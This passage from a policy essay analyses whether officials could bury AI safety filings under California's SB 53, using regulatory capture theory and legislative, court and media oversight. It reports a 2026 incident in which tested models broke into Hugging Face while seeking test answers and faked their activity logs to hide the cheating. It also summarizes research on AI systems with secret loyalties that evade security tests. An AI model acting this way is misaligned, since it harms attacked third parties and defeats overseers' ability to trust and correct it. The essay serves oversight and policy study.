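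The legislature can meet this condition by raising the reward or by making favors harder to deliver, for instance by limiting the jobs officials can take later. It can also reduce what the firm gains from silence. In the monopoly model, Congress does this by limiting the firm's extra profit, even though the firm then has less reason to cut its costs. If a law banned an AI model as soon as its developer reported a danger, the developer would have a strong reason to want the report buried. Starting with questions and a deadline would weaken that reason, but might leave a dangerous model running for longer.

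When the condition holds, no one in the model exchanges favors, but the threat of collusion still affects how Congress designs the rules. Laffont and Tirole therefore describe attempts at capture as probably just the "tip of the iceberg." A lack of known bribes doesn't show that the risk is unimportant.

Laffont and Tirole also consider cash bribes uncommon. An official is more likely to favor a firm in the hope of a job with it or its lawyers, or out of friendship with someone in the industry. A firm can help an agency by not criticizing it in public. It can also help elected officials who influence the agency, through campaign contributions or by mobilizing its employees and shareholders. The two sides may never discuss a deal. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that military officers who were too tough on contractors might damage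 their chances of a second career in the industry.

*A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, a later paper by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, shows that the waste in a secret deal varies with how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. An official who dislikes risk would want a larger favor for a deal that might become public, so secrecy could reduce the favor needed to keep the official silent.

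### How secrecy lowers the chance of exposure

SB 53 doesn't offer officials a reward for acting on a warning, so much of their motive to act has to come from fear of exposure. Suppose an official gets a favor worth 10 for burying a report and keeps it even if exposed. Exposure would bring a loss of 100 through damage to the official's career and reputation, and perhaps legal trouble. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected loss is 100 × *p*, so the official can expect to gain from burying the report when *p* is below 10%.

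A reward for revealing the warning would lower that threshold. If the reward were worth 4 to the official, silence would bring a net gain of only 6 before accounting for the risk of exposure, and would be worthwhile only if that risk was below 6%.

Outsiders can expose the agency only if they learn both that it received a warning and that it did nothing. The chance of exposure is the chance that they learn about the warning, multiplied by the chance that they then learn about the inaction. The percentages below are invented to show how layers of secrecy combine. Each row includes the secrecy of the rows above it.

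| Secrecy | Chance that outsiders learn of the warning | Chance that they then learn of the inaction | Chance of exposure | Official's average gain or loss from burying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the developer publishes the warning | 80% | 50% | 40% | −30 |
| The filing is confidential | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Only a few officials may read it | 10% | 50% | 5% | +5 |
| The agency withholds its own records | 10% | 20% | 2% | +8 |
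| The agency won't confirm that it has a filing | 5% | 20% | 1% | +9 |

A tougher penalty could make up for some of this secrecy, but with a 1% chance of exposure, it would have to exceed 1,000, ten times the original penalty, to deter the official. There is a limit to how much the penalty can grow, because an official can lose a career only once.

A catastrophe might expose the official. Suppose the warning has a 5% chance of coming true, and an investigation would then certainly reveal that the agency had ignored it. The chance of exposure rises from 1% to about 6%, which is still too low to deter the official, unless the official would lose far more than 100 from the disgrace after a catastrophe. The official might therefore bury the warning because it will probably never come true, even though a 5% chance of catastrophe would be terrible for the public.

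Many officials would act on a warning because it is their job or because it frightens them. Guilt would give them another reason not to stay silent. But if conscience is the only safeguard, nothing stops an official who lacks one from burying a report.

Tirole argues that long relationships can also make collusion easier, and that this is one reason organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. California's need-to-know rule may lengthen these relationships, because a few officials could deal with the same few developers for years.

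### When the government gains from silence

The model assumes a principal who wants the truth. If a president instead wants to use the AI system in the hypothetical case for military planning, and acting on the warning would mean switching it off, the official who raises the alarm might lose a promotion rather than earn a reward. Even an official who wanted nothing from the developer would then have a reason to stay quiet.

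Officials could also gain politically from burying a report. A governor might not want to admit before an election that a major employer in the state had lost control of a model, or that the state's safety law had failed to prevent it.

Laffont and Tirole admit that their well-meaning Congress is an oversimplification, since interest groups also influence its members. They suggest that the "agency" in the model could stand for both a regulator and the congressional committee that oversees it, with the rest of Congress as the principal. If the rest of Congress gains from silence too, voters are the only principal left. Voters can't give an official a bonus for honesty, but they can remove the politicians in charge if they know what happened. A confidential report to the government doesn't help them unless someone outside the government can see how officials responded.

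*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme version of this problem. Leaders who want to seize power today need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help. The paper warns that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties that pass security tests and reveal themselves only after the military has started using them. A few officials or executives could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design.

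A safety filing might be the first sign of such a plan. A developer's staff could find, for example, that a model for the armed forces secretly favored one politician's orders. If that politician's allies ran the receiving agency, the warning would go to the people it was about. They would have far more to gain from burying it than an official hoping for a job. If AI had also replaced much of the agency's staff, fewer people could leak the report.

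The paper is about what future AI could make possible, and doesn't show that any government has tried this. Its argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace the people a coup now needs, and on one group controlling it before others can respond. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for secret loyalties, giving several groups access to the most capable systems, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Each measure would make it harder for one group to hide a danger it knew about.

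Governments are also rarely united. A California official may gain nothing from a secret that helps the White House, and might want to reveal it. In Illinois, an official who wanted to bury an incident report would have to worry about the Attorney General, who also receives it. But SB 53's exceptions for federal activity and contracts mean California officials might never hear about a danger from a federal project.

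### Fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, for instance by holding hearings or examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, then step in when somebody does. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time, so a Congress that holds few hearings may still be monitoring its agencies.

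The consumer group that used FOIA to find near collisions missing from the FAA's count acted as a fire alarm. If FOIA had exempted that whole category of original reports, the group might never have noticed the omissions.

A buried AI report is especially unlikely to set off an alarm. Someone whose disability benefits an agency wrongly stops will notice and complain, but people endangered by an unreleased model don't know the model exists. The developer knows, but it benefits from the silence. Its competitors might be glad to complain, but they can't see the filing either. That leaves employees of the developer or the agency, who would take a personal risk by speaking up. Legislators could go back to police patrols, checking the agency's work themselves, but each may prefer to let a colleague do it.

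Scholars disagree about how well legislators control agencies. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes how some assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision to an agency means giving up control of it. Others see how much oversight legislators carry out and assume that it is enough. Confidential filings support the first view, because they give officials information that legislators lack, in addition to greater expertise.

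### Letting a public-interest group see everything

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, proposed adding a public-interest group to the dealings between a regulator and a firm. In their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the group and all its members can see everything the regulator sees, and the group takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm. If the regulator doesn't enforce the law, the group has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

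Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the government inspector, attend the meetings afterward, and receive copies of the inspection report and later letters. If the inspector failed to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could pursue the case. By 1992 most Australian states had introduced similar reforms.

In the hypothetical case, the proposal would let a group read the developer's warning and see that Cal OES had no correspondence about it. The group could ask why and, if the developer had broken the law, sue the developer. If the developer had acted legally, the group would have less to sue over, because SB 53 doesn't set a general safety standard.

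In Laffont and Tirole's basic model, a group can influence the regulator only by paying it to hide information, so groups that want information revealed have no influence. In the published version of their paper, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), they concluded that interest groups have more power when they benefit from Congress being poorly informed. Outsiders in the model cannot check the regulator themselves, but Laffont and Tirole note that public groups could do more good if they acted as watchdogs and brought new information.

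But a watchdog may also benefit from silence. In one version of the model, environmentalists want a factory to produce less. If the regulator hides that the factory's costs are high, Congress orders less production than it would if it knew. So the environmentalists gain from the regulator's silence when costs are high, and the firm gains from it when costs are low. An AI safety group might also benefit from silence if it had helped design the state's system and publishing the report would embarrass it.

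Ayres and Braithwaite accept that firms can win over public-interest groups too, and they propose competition as the remedy. They say rival groups should be able to see the deals and try to replace the group that made them. That group's own members should also be able to vote out a representative who has become too friendly with the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite also want the state to pay for technical experts if a group can't afford its own.

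This would be hard to do with AI filings while protecting dangerous details. If every member of several groups could read a filing, an attacker could join one of them. A state could give access to only a few vetted representatives, but so few people would be easier to win over.

A larger group is harder to buy off. In the earlier example, each person faces a 2% chance of exposure and a loss of 100 if exposed, so each would need a favor worth more than 2, which would cost the developer more than 4. A developer that stood to gain 20 from silence could therefore buy off four people but not five. A larger group would also be more likely to include someone who refused any favor.

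Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical." *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups can influence regulators, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. Subtle influence is a serious problem for AI, because many of the people who understand a filing well enough to challenge an agency may have worked for a developer or hope to.

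### Why innocent and guilty silence look alike

Officials who seem too friendly with a company may be doing their job well. Ayres and Braithwaite explain this with an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm has to reduce its sulfur pollution:

| Firm | Regulator | Pollution removed | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its best | Flexible | 100 tons | $2 million |
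| Does its best | Strict | 125 tons | $4 million |
| Evades the rules | Flexible | 50 tons | $1 million |
| Evades the rules | Strict | 75 tons | $3 million |

A flexible regulator gets a good result from an honest firm, which can find cheaper ways to reduce pollution than the rules require, but the worst result from a firm that cheats. An outsider who sees only that the regulator is relaxed can't tell whether the firm is honest without measuring its sulfur emissions. For an unreleased AI model, there may be no such measurement, because the harm hasn't happened yet.

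Ayres and Braithwaite even argue that a little capture can be useful if it makes officials consider a firm's costs and stop making pointless demands. Cal OES might reasonably decide not to pursue a developer that had already fixed the problem in its filing, but that decision could look just like a favor in the agency's records.

The conditions that favor cooperation between regulators and companies also favor corruption. A study of 96 Australian regulators by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies when they oversaw just a few, all in the same industry. Agencies also cooperated more when the same inspectors visited regularly and many of them had worked in the industry. Agencies that oversee frontier AI have few companies to deal with, and may need to hire from them to find enough experts. These ties could help the agencies understand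 the filings, or make them reluctant to act on them.

Baxter found a similar problem in banking, where private firms also play a public role. He concluded that it is very hard, and perhaps sometimes impossible, to tell who has captured whom.

Collusion is probably much rarer than understaffing or honest mistakes. A tired official can leave a report unread, and an expert can misjudge a new kind of danger, but collusion requires both sides to want silence and to trust each other to keep it.

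Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agencies failed to act on 100 alarming filings: 70 because they were short of staff, 25 because an official misjudged the danger and five because of collusion. An outsider who knew only that an agency had failed to act on one of these filings would be wrong to accuse it of collusion 95 times out of 100. But agencies that blamed every case on a lack of staff would be wrong 30 times, and outsiders couldn't tell which 30.

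The agency's own records might help show why it ignored a report. If it was short of staff, there would probably be a backlog of filings from every developer. If an expert had made an honest mistake, there might be notes explaining the decision. Collusion would be more likely if the agency had handled other companies' warnings promptly but ignored one developer's, especially if the official responsible soon went to work there. Even this wouldn't prove collusion, since busy officials don't always take notes and honest ones also change jobs.

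Understaffing can be deliberate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, consider a supervisor who takes a payment to stop monitoring, rather than one who finds something and hides it. They conclude that the principal can sometimes ignore this risk, for example if monitoring is inexpensive and likely to produce information. A developer's summary is easy to open, but an agency may need expensive specialists to judge whether it understates a danger. Politicians who preferred not to know could refuse to pay for those specialists. Officials would then have no need to bury an alarming report, because nobody at the agency would recognize it as alarming.

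## Could legislators find out?

SB 53 doesn't give members of the California Legislature a right to read safety filings. Legislators could use older powers, including subpoenas and audits, to uncover a buried report, but they would need some reason to do so. In August 2026, after the first publicly confirmed break-ins by AI models acting on their own, a committee chair asked Cal OES whether it had received any reports and didn't get a clear answer.

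### What officials may pass on

Under the text of SB 53 on the legal research website Counsel Stack, the Attorney General or Cal OES "may transmit" incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

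SB 53 lets officials decide whether to send an incident report to legislators, so an official who wants to bury one can keep it without giving a written reason. The law lists several reasons for caution but none for sending a report, so an official could easily defend a decision to keep it. The Attorney General might be more willing to share reports, because voters elect the Attorney General separately from the Governor, who is in charge of Cal OES. But developers send their reports to Cal OES, which doesn't have to give the Attorney General a copy.

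The hypothetical filing would be even harder for legislators to see. It is an internal-use summary, which SB 53 doesn't list among the documents that officials may transmit. A legislator could argue that a committee overseeing the agency has a "need to know," but the law limits access to "personnel," which sounds more like the agency's own staff. SB 53 neither forbids nor requires Cal OES to tell legislators how many summaries it has received or how many it has followed up.

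### The yearly report

Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

Legislators will at least be able to tell if the report is late. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature, lists a due date for every year through 2038, with space for the filing date and a link. Cal OES has a backlog of disaster reports, so it would not be surprising if this report were late too.

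The yearly report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't define "review", but reading an incident report and then deliberately ignoring it would probably count. The totals should therefore include a report that officials read and ignored, but would omit one that nobody opened. Cal OES doesn't have to describe what it did about any of the incidents.

| What happened during the year | What the yearly report must include |
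|---|---|
| A developer reported an incident, and Cal OES acted | The incident, without identifying the developer |
| A developer reported an incident, and Cal OES read the report but ignored it | The incident, without identifying the developer |
| A developer reported an incident, and nobody at Cal OES reviewed it | Nothing |
| A developer had an incident but did not report it | Nothing |
| A developer sent an internal-use summary | Nothing, whatever Cal OES did |

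Suppose Cal OES ignored the hypothetical filing in March 2027. A legislator reading the yearly report in January 2028 would find no sign of the filing. Suppose also that the model had meanwhile deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and the developer had reported this as a critical safety incident. The yearly report might then mention one case of deception by a model. The legislator could ask for details, but would have no reason to suspect that Cal OES had received an earlier warning about the same model.

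New York's first yearly report is due in 2028, a year after its law takes effect. The state must publish a list of large frontier developers, which will give its legislators an advantage over California's. If the list had six companies on it, each with a quarterly schedule, the state should receive up to 24 internal-use summaries a year. A legislator could ask how many had arrived and how many had led to questions for the developer. A California legislator would first have to work out which companies SB 53 covers.

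### Subpoenas, audits and budgets

California legislators also have powers that don't depend on SB 53. The law exempts safety filings from the Public Records Act, but a legislative subpoena is not a public-records request. A committee with subpoena power can order officials to testify and hand over documents.

Cal OES could respond by claiming California's privilege for information that officials acquire in confidence, which applies in legislative hearings as well as in court. That privilege is usually conditional, but it becomes absolute if a statute forbids disclosure, and Cal OES could argue that the need-to-know rule forbids disclosing internal-use summaries. Cal OES would have more trouble refusing to say when a summary arrived and whether anyone replied.

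The committee could also subpoena the developer, which should have copies of its report and any reply. But the developer wouldn't have the agency's internal notes, so its records might not show whether officials misjudged the warning or deliberately ignored it.

An audit may be a better way to find out. The Joint Legislative Audit Committee can ask the California State Auditor to examine an agency. The auditor can read an agency's confidential records unless a confidentiality law specifically bars the auditor from doing so, and SB 53 does not. In the hypothetical case, the auditor could see the warning and the lack of any response. The auditor couldn't publish the warning, but could tell legislators that Cal OES had failed to follow up on a filing.

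Legislators also control Cal OES's budget. They could make part of its funding conditional on the agency reporting how many filings it received and how quickly staff read them. Cutting the budget as punishment could backfire, though, because an agency with fewer specialists would probably leave more filings unread.

A case from 2000 shows what a California committee can do once it has evidence. Cindy Ossias, a lawyer at the state's Department of Insurance, gave legislative staff confidential reports on how insurers had mishandled claims from the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Insurance Commissioner Chuck Quackenbush had let the insurers avoid large fines by donating to foundations he had created, and some of the money paid for television advertisements featuring him. The Assembly held hearings. Quackenbush resigned shortly before he was due to testify under oath, and prosecutors never charged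 him.

The Assembly's powers were enough to force out a statewide official, but it used them only after an employee risked her job to leak the reports. Someone would probably have to tip off legislators about a buried AI report too. Even then, a committee chair might not want to embarrass a governor from the same party.

### What Congress can demand

Congress can investigate the federal government's failure to act. In the 1920s, the Senate looked into why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted suspected lawbreakers. It subpoenaed his brother, a banker, who refused to appear. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled that the Senate could compel him to testify, because his evidence could help it decide what laws to pass.

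Federal agencies also can't use FOIA's exemptions against Congress, because the statute "is not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. § 552(d)). If the developer in the hypothetical case had sent its warning to the Commerce Department, officials could cite Exemption 4 to refuse a journalist's request, but not a Senate committee's. To refuse the committee, they would need another reason, such as executive privilege, which protects some of the President's communications and the government's internal deliberations.

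They could also cite a separate secrecy law, but some such laws make an exception for Congress. The 2018 export-control law lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee obtain information that companies have given the Commerce Department under that law. That should include what Anthropic told the department about the models it suspended in June 2026. The public may not see this information, but those members could use it to check how the department responded.

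Individual members have much less power than committees. The Justice Department interprets "Congress" in Section 552(d) to mean each house and its committees. A senator who doesn't chair a committee generally has no more right to a document than a member of the public, even when asking on official business.

A 1928 law gives small groups of legislators more leverage. Any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, or any seven members of its House counterpart, can request information from a federal agency about matters their committee handles. Presidents of both parties have resisted such requests. A lawsuit that could have settled whether members can enforce the law ended in 2023, before the Supreme Court ruled.

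Even a subpoena can take years to enforce if the administration resists. In 2012, the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a failed operation against gun traffickers. A House committee sued for the documents, and the two sides didn't settle until 2019, four years after Holder left office. With a similar delay, legislators might not see an AI safety report until the model it describes is no longer in use.

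Section 552(d) applies only to federal agencies, so it wouldn't help a senator who wanted a filing from Cal OES.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had gained access to the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. One of the models was an unreleased research prototype.

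Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Meta disclosed an incident too.

SB 53 might have given California some warning about the prototype, because OpenAI is large enough that it must send internal-use summaries to Cal OES. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If the company had assessed the risk and sent a summary by the end of June, officials could have read about the problem before the models attacked Hugging Face.

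There is no evidence that OpenAI sent such a summary. It may not have assessed the activity in time, or may not have thought it posed a catastrophic risk. To find out whether OpenAI sent one, legislators would have had to ask the company or Cal OES, and both appeared before them on August 10.

### The hearing on August 10

Two California State Assembly committees, one on cybersecurity and one on privacy and consumer protection, had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the news broke. The agenda set aside two hours, including 40 minutes for Cal OES and a private cybersecurity company to speak and answer questions.

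*Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a CalMatters transcript, begins with a panel from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told them it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She then asked who should be liable for attacks by AI models. Neither representative said whether their company had sent the state any filings. OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said he couldn't yet classify the Hugging Face incident legally because the company was still investigating.

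Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, testified on the second panel. He said the agency had opened its portal for reports and could receive quarterly internal-use summaries, but he didn't say whether it had received any. He acknowledged that the public knew about the recent incidents because companies had chosen to disclose them, not because the law required it.

More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Snow also said that Cal OES was establishing procedures to ensure the state had "clear response options" and involved the right agencies when a report arrived. If a developer had sent an alarming report in the spring, the official who opened it might not have known what to do next, which would be a serious failing but different from deliberately suppressing the report.

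Bauer-Kahan then asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through the portal. He replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan didn't ask again but turned to whether the threshold was too high, and Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating it.

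The most natural interpretation is that OpenAI had not filed an incident report about Hugging Face. Snow didn't say whether another developer had reported something else, or whether any company had sent an internal-use summary. He may have thought Bauer-Kahan was asking only about OpenAI, or he may not have known the number. The committees had sent him questions in advance, and the topics he listed at the start were mostly about protecting the state from cyberattacks. He may also have believed the number was confidential, although SB 53 doesn't say so.

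Legislators therefore left the hearing without knowing whether the portal contained any reports. Cal OES may have received none, or it may have received some and handled them all properly. Nothing Snow said suggests that the agency had ignored a warning, but his answer doesn't rule it out.

The yearly report due in January 2027 should partly answer Bauer-Kahan's question, since it has to cover any incidents that Cal OES reviewed in 2026. It won't have to include the number of internal-use summaries. A legislator could ask for that number in writing before then, and a refusal would at least show that Cal OES considered it secret.

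### Whether the threshold applied

Snow may have been right that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident. Wiener also thinks the law didn't cover it. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

But legislators didn't test Snow's conclusion against the whole list. Bauer-Kahan described the threshold as death or injury to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is only part of its definition of a critical safety incident. The Assembly's background paper described reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor the paper mentioned deception by a model, which a developer may have to report even if nobody has been hurt.

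That category became more relevant later in August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its findings. Mission Local reports that the models, running as a large group of AI agents, had faked parts of their own activity logs. METR's president, Chris Painter, later testified that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

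This happened during a test, but SB 53 excludes deception only if the test was designed to provoke it, and this one was designed to measure hacking ability. The law also requires that the deception show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have a better argument on that requirement, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether it was met. When an agency decides that an incident doesn't count, legislators need to know its reasons as well as its conclusion, but the committees didn't ask Snow for the reasons.

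### How much OpenAI let outsiders investigate

With so little information from the state, legislators relied on OpenAI. Lindsay promised them a full report on the incident and said outside organizations were conducting their own reviews because the company didn't want to review itself. Bauer-Kahan said this voluntary account would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

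OpenAI published its report in late August, along with the findings of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The outside investigators learned a great deal about what the agents had done. Painter told senators that about 10,000 agents took part in the test and that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 helped to attack Hugging Face.

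The investigators learned much less about how the company had behaved. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when."

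Those dates matter as much as the hacking to legislators checking on Cal OES. OpenAI could hardly have warned the state in June if it didn't understand the danger until July. But if it understood the danger in May, legislators would have good reason to ask whether it told Cal OES and, if so, what officials did.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees might now be more careful about what they tell outside investigators, including those from a legislature.

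### Subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general can demand information that OpenAI left out of its report. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers. Alabama went further and announced a subpoena on August 24, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

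California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the investigation covers incidents involving the company and its models, and the office is also monitoring whether the AI industry complies with California law. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable."

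Bonta's investigation could also reveal something about Cal OES, although the agency is not its target. If he obtained all the filings OpenAI had sent the state, he could compare them with the agency's records. SB 53 would let him pass any incident reports to the Legislature. But prosecutors usually keep evidence confidential during an investigation, so legislators might have to wait until he sued OpenAI, settled with it or closed the case.

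### Demands from Congress

On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation. He asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to answer 16 questions and provide a wide range of documents by October 1. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report.

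The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information they could use to assess the safety of OpenAI's models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it had already carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. That month, Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail."

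Both senators had made requests, which a company can decline more easily than a subpoena. Hawley's subcommittee invited Altman to testify at a hearing on September 30, but he declined. The senators heard instead from outside experts, including Painter, who could describe what the agents had done but had agreed not to examine how OpenAI had responded.

By then, other incidents besides Hugging Face had come to light. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations of misaligned activity by its models. Reuters had linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that policymakers didn't know how many such incidents had occurred, because companies might never report many of them publicly.

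Kim was concerned about what companies keep from the public. A company might also have told an agency about an incident the public never heard of, and Hawley's investigation wasn't designed to find that out. He asked about the Hugging Face incident and how OpenAI responded, so even complete answers might not reveal whether any government office had received a warning.

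## Could a court, a journalist or an employee bring it to light?

A lawsuit could uncover a buried report, because exempting a document from public-records law does not keep it out of court. But most suits need an injury or a broken law, and the hypothetical filing involves neither. Journalists can't get the filing itself, though they might get records showing whether anyone answered it. The most likely source is an employee who has seen it, and California protects employees only if they tell certain people.

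### How a case could arise

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. If the Attorney General sued a developer for breaking its safety framework, the developer might reply that it had told Cal OES about the danger and heard nothing back. It would then have a reason to demand the agency's records, and its defense could reveal that the agency had not responded.

In the hypothetical case, however, the Attorney General would have no grounds to sue. The developer assessed the risk and sent an honest summary on time, and SB 53 does not penalize an agency for ignoring it. A city or citizen who thought the Attorney General too lenient could not seek the penalties themselves. The Attorney General's office also normally defends state agencies in court, so suing a developer could embarrass one of its own clients.

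SB 53 doesn't limit people's existing rights, so someone injured by a model could sue the developer for negligence. To prove that the developer knew about the danger, the plaintiff could ask for the developer's copy of the filing and anything Cal OES had sent back.

The California Court of Appeal's *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000) shows why SB 53's public-records exemption wouldn't defeat such a demand. A bankruptcy trustee had sued Stuart Marylander, a former hospital executive, over his company's purchase of two hospitals at an allegedly inflated price. A state agency had guaranteed the loan. Marylander argued that the agency's unreasonable conduct had caused much of the loss, and he asked for officials' memos to the Governor's office about the company's troubles. The agency refused because public-records law exempts letters to the Governor. The trial judge agreed without reading the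 memos.

The appeals court ruled that the judge was wrong. Anyone can request records under public-records law, even out of curiosity, so its exemptions don't settle what a party to a lawsuit may see. The court told the judge to weigh Marylander's need for the memos against the state's need for confidentiality. A developer that blamed Cal OES for ignoring its warning would be in much the same position as Marylander.

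### What the state and the developer could still withhold

Cal OES would have to rely on California's *Evidence Code section 1040*, the privilege for information that officials acquire in confidence. *Official-information privilege*, a chapter of a legal handbook, describes it as the only privilege a public body can claim on the ground that government information needs to stay secret. A judge weighing the two sides' needs can't consider an agency's interest in winning a case to which it is a party.

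As in a legislative hearing, Cal OES would probably argue that the need-to-know rule makes the privilege absolute for internal-use reports. The plaintiff could reply that a rule about which staff may read a report doesn't stop the agency from giving it to a judge. The privilege also lets an agency prevent other people from disclosing official information, so Cal OES might try to block the developer from handing over its own copy. That claim would be weaker because the developer wrote the report and didn't learn its contents from the state.

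Developers have a separate privilege for trade secrets. *Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1992) involved a 1988 crash that killed Lydia Rios, allegedly because a Firestone tire failed. Her family asked for the company's rubber formulas, and the trial judge ordered Firestone to provide them in confidence. The California Court of Appeal overturned the order. It said that relevance was not enough and that the family had not shown it needed the formulas.

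The trade-secret privilege does not apply if it would help conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice." In a 1924 case, a worker injured by an exploding flare won the right to learn its ingredients because the court considered them indispensable to finding out the truth. Someone injured by an escaped AI model would probably have trouble getting the developer's training methods. They would have a much better claim to see a warning that the model might escape, since it would help prove what the company knew.

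### How evidence can stay out of public view

Even if the plaintiff got the filing, the public might not see it. Parties usually exchange sensitive documents under a *protective order*, which limits who may read them and for what purpose.

The California Courts' *Rule 2.550. Sealed records* (2026) presumes that court records are open. It applies to documents that someone uses at trial or asks the judge to rely on in deciding the case, but not to documents that the parties only exchange, or that they file while arguing over what to exchange. In *Overstock.com*, a 2014 case against Goldman Sachs, a California appeals court held that confidential documents with no bearing on the judge's decision should have stayed confidential, even though the parties had filed them.

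A judge may seal a document that the rule covers only after finding that an overriding interest, such as protecting a trade secret, would probably be harmed otherwise and that no milder measure would protect it. The judge may seal only the passages that need it. The California Courts' *Rule 2.551. Procedures for filing records under seal* (2025) bars the parties from sealing a record by agreement alone. Journalists can object to sealing, according to a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

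A judge could therefore seal the part of the hypothetical filing that explains how the model might escape, but would struggle to justify sealing the date Cal OES received it. But if the developer settled early, the filing might never become a court record.

### Suing the agency for doing nothing

Courts rarely order an agency to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states that planned to execute them with drugs it hadn't approved for that use. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff and usually understands those choices better than a judge does. It also reasoned that an agency that does nothing isn't coercing anyone,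 and compared the agency's decision to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

Congress can overcome the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court's example was a union election law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties, though one buried report would hardly prove such a policy.

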